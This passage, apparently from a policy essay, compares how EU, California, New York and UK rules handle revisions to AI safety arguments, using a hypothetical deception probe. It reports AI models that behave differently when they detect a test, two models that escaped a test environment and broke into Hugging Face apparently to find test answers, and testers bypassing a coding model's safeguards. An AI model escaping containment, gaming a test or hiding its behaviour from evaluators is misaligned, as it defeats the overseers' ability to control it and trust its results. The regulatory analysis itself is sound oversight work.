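Advance registration therefore made the changes visible, but only to people willing to spend hours looking, who had no power to get them corrected. Registration works better when a regulator checks for changes. The FDA's advisers could object so clearly to aducanumab partly because Biogen had set the main outcome of both trials beforehand, and everyone could see that the drug had failed on it in one of them.

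AI developers could register their evaluations in the same way. Before running a test, a developer would file the model version, the number of runs, the passing threshold, and the reasons it might exclude a run. For its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had to file a failure condition and a plan for follow-up questions. Registration wouldn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test. It would also need to cover tests the developer ran but never published, or the developer could register 20 tests and report only the best one.

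### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Aviation regulators can learn from many similar aircraft, each carrying flight recorders. After the Lion Air crash, investigators could compare two flights of the same aircraft with the same fault. AI developers release only a few leading models a year, and each differs from the last in ways that nobody fully understands. Millions of people may use a single model, which provides plenty of data about common faults. But all its copies have the same weaknesses, so a rare and dangerous one could appear in many places before anyone has studied the first case. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which aircraft don't do.

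AI also changes much faster. The 737 MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months while FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing Boeing's changes. OpenAI replaced its shelved model within about two months. If a regulator took 20 months to review a revised assumption about an AI model, the developer would probably have stopped using the model before the review ended. A regulator could instead review the assumptions a developer carries over from one model to the next, such as how far a probe's success on planted flaws applies to natural ones.

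The nuclear rule is the hardest to copy because it depends on methods the regulator has already approved, and no such methods exist for detecting hidden goals. AI evaluators also have good reasons to change their methods often, since old tests become too easy or models learn to recognize them. If developers needed approval for every change, they might keep using bad tests to avoid the delay.

A regulator could allow a developer to change its method but require it to run the old and new methods on the same model and report both results. If the old probe flags 40 transcripts and the new one flags only 3 of them, the developer would have to explain why the new probe didn't flag the other 37. This wouldn't show which probe was right, and it would take more computing time. But the regulator would know that the change in method had changed the result, and could ask for both probes to be tested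 on models whose goals are already known.

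## What AI rules require when a safety argument is revised

In the European Union, California, New York and Britain, AI developers can change the methods behind their safety arguments without permission. EU and California rules require the largest developers to disclose some changes and give reasons for them. US nuclear plant operators, by contrast, sometimes need permission before they make such changes.

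### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, which assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will have these duties.

Before putting a model on the EU market, a company that has signed the Code must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. The report must include "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case. It must also give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold." The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for much the same thing.

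The Code doesn't say how exact these conditions must be. The developer with the deception probe could write "more than 5 flags in 1,000 transcripts" or "strong evidence that the model is less trustworthy than we believed." Either might satisfy the Code, but only the first would stop the developer from arguing later about whether the condition had been met.

A company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined." The Code's examples include:

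- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or uses have changed materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- something has happened to "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations," meaning how well test results carry over to real use.

The last example covers evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested. An update also requires a full new risk assessment, and the company may reuse only the parts of the old one that are still appropriate. A developer who blames a bad result on evaluation awareness would therefore have to explain why good results from similar tests still count as evidence.

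Each update must include a changelog that describes "how and why" the report has changed. A company must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of its confirmation, without redactions unless national security law requires them. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

But the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it decides the risk is unacceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, and assess it again. The company doesn't need the AI Office's agreement to release a model. The office may not have the full report at release, because a company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends the justification first.

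The European Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office could use these powers against a developer whose revised argument it found unconvincing, but people might already be using the model by then.

### California and New York

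California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model crosses one.

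A company that makes "a material modification" to its framework must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days." The law sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require anyone to approve it. A company could raise a threshold on the day it releases a model and explain the change four weeks later.

SB 53 mainly regulates large developers' safety frameworks and sets fewer requirements for the safety argument for each model. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, but it doesn't have to say what evidence would show that an assessment was wrong. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

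The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for breaking the framework. The penalty for either is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered by these duties. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

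Blaming the test can also affect whether a company has to report an incident. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently looking for the answers to the test. KQED reported that the incident fell outside California's law, which may be because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior."

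In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, thinks such rules may be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Monitoring records would help a regulator check a developer's excuse, because they would be made before anyone had a reason to explain away what the model did.

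Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

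New York's law may turn out to differ from California's mainly in its regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. The office might be able to require developers to state failure conditions, or to keep a dated record of every threshold, without a new law.

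### Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models when companies give it access, but it can't refuse to approve one. EU Code drafters remarked that it "does not even have regulation to enforce." The UK government has pledged to place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example of what the institute can do without such powers. OpenAI gave the institute early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In about 10 hours, the institute's testers developed a way around the model's safeguards. This method worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI disclosed the result and released the model.

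### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The same release led to an early test of SB 53. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it couldn't rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards that a model at this level needs, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment," meaning wide use within the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke both its framework and SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

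In the system card, OpenAI had already given its reading of the clause. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant that a model needs these safeguards only if it has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

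The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework table's column on risks, which describes how a model with long-range autonomy might bypass OpenAI's own controls. The column on safeguards doesn't make long-range autonomy a condition. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard is pointless where the risk it addresses doesn't exist. Its critics can answer that if OpenAI had wanted to limit the requirement, it would have put the limit in the requirement itself. An earlier outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, read the clause as the critics do, although it added "probably." The critics seem to have the better reading, but OpenAI's is not absurd.

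Another passage makes the framework harder to interpret. In a table of less developed risk categories, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any main category. Read literally, this would also have applied to earlier OpenAI models, because the company already treated them as High in biology. But the column is headed "Potential response," and OpenAI could say that the entry concerns only models with long-range autonomy.

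The two readings differ less than they seem to in what OpenAI had to prove. The framework lets a company argue in its report that a model is safe because it can't carry out tasks autonomously. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI might have satisfied the clause by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, it could skip that report and rely on a much less thorough judgment.

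OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was weak. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Elsewhere in the system card, it wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours, but the security company Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. None of this proves that the model could have carried out a serious cyberattack unaided, which is roughly how the framework defines long-range autonomy. But OpenAI was inconsistent in assuming that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule this out, while assuming that the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence otherwise.

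A court could settle what the clause means, since courts often interpret ambiguous documents, but only the Attorney General can bring the case. The office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Under the framework, an internal OpenAI group makes the final decision when it's unclear whether a model is covered, and there is no provision for an outside judge.

Popper would have given OpenAI some credit for stating its new reading openly, but would also have asked it to treat the reworded framework as a new one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, complained that OpenAI had neither admitted to breaking its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in a later version. If its note only explained the old wording, SB 53 required nothing more, but if the note changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified version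 and a justification within 30 days.

A similar argument followed the Hugging Face incident in July. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that one of the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra, and strengthened its safeguards. Critics could cite the exact sentence they thought applied, but OpenAI decided which of its models had reached the threshold.

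### When developers rewrite their own thresholds

A company that finds its framework inconvenient can also rewrite it. In 2025, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels from its framework because it hadn't been using them, and it moved the risks of AI persuasion out of the framework. It gave reasons for both changes. It also added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause states its condition in advance, but that condition depends on what a competitor does, not on evidence that OpenAI's own model is safe.

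Anthropic reworded the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, after its models had become too capable for many of its tests for automated research. There is a good case for allowing such changes, because a company that sets a threshold years ahead has to guess what dangerous models will look like. If it guesses badly, it may argue over old wording instead of measuring the danger. But Zvi Mowshowitz worries that companies will find such faults in their thresholds whenever a model crosses one.

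A regulator could meet both concerns by letting a company change its thresholds for future models, while judging each current model by the thresholds in force when its testing began. If an old threshold was a mistake, the company could ask for an exception and explain why. SB 53 has no rule that fixes a model's thresholds once its testing begins.

Companies can also choose which document to put a promise in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI keeps a separate *Preparedness Framework*, partly for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A promise made only in the *Preparedness Framework* may be easier to withdraw.

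### The four replies under these rules

Suppose the developer had written the probe, its limit of 5 flags and its definition of "hidden goal" into both its California framework and its EU Model Report, and the probe flagged 40 transcripts after the model's release.

| Developer's reply | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reacts to talk about deception | Reassess the risk, update the report and explain the change | Publish and justify any material change to how the framework uses the probe |
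| The model recognized the test | The same, and explain why results from similar tests still count | Nothing, if the framework stays the same |
| "Hidden goal" has a narrower meaning | Record and explain the new definition, and justify the risk under it | Publish and justify the new definition, if the change is material |
| The limit is now 50 | Record and explain the new limit, and show that the risk is still acceptable | Publish and justify the new limit, if the change is material |

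Nobody has to approve any of these replies in advance. New York will require the developer to follow its own framework, as California does, unless the new office writes stricter rules. In Britain, the developer could give any of the four replies without telling the AI Security Institute.

The reply about evaluation awareness requires the least of the developer under SB 53, because the developer doesn't have to change its framework. It may require the most under the EU Code, since it casts doubt on other results in the report. Raising the limit is the easiest change for outsiders to notice, but only because this developer had published a number. If the framework had said that the company "uses interpretability tools where appropriate," the developer could have raised the limit without changing the framework. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder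 to violate and seldom need changing.

### The powers and records a regulator would need

A regulator applying the holists' view needs to see every assumption behind a prediction and the evidence for each. The EU Code partly meets this need by requiring companies to report all relevant evaluation results and provide at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. It would need all 40 flagged transcripts to check whether they were about fraud or spying, and enough experts to read them and form their own judgment. The Code's drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

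Popper's rules require a record of the developer's predictions, limits and definitions, dated before the test. To follow Lakatos, a regulator would also need a list of every later revision, with the prediction that came with each one and whether it came true. The EU changelogs should record the revisions and the reasons for them, but companies don't have to follow up on their predictions. The regulator would also need the power to order a new test, because otherwise a developer could leave a testable excuse untested.

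A Bayesian regulator needs to know how often the probe catches deceptive models and how often it wrongly flags honest ones. The regulator also needs the developer's confidence in the core claim and in the probe, written down before the test. The EU Code lets companies describe a risk in words such as "moderate," but Bayes's theorem requires numerical probabilities. A regulator with access to the model and the probe could measure some of these rates itself instead of relying on the developer's figures.

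The safety engineers' view requires a list of unresolved doubts and the power to refuse a release until the developer has dealt with them. The Commission's power to order a recall is the nearest equivalent in these rules. A recall could work for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but nobody can reliably recall copies that people have been allowed to download.
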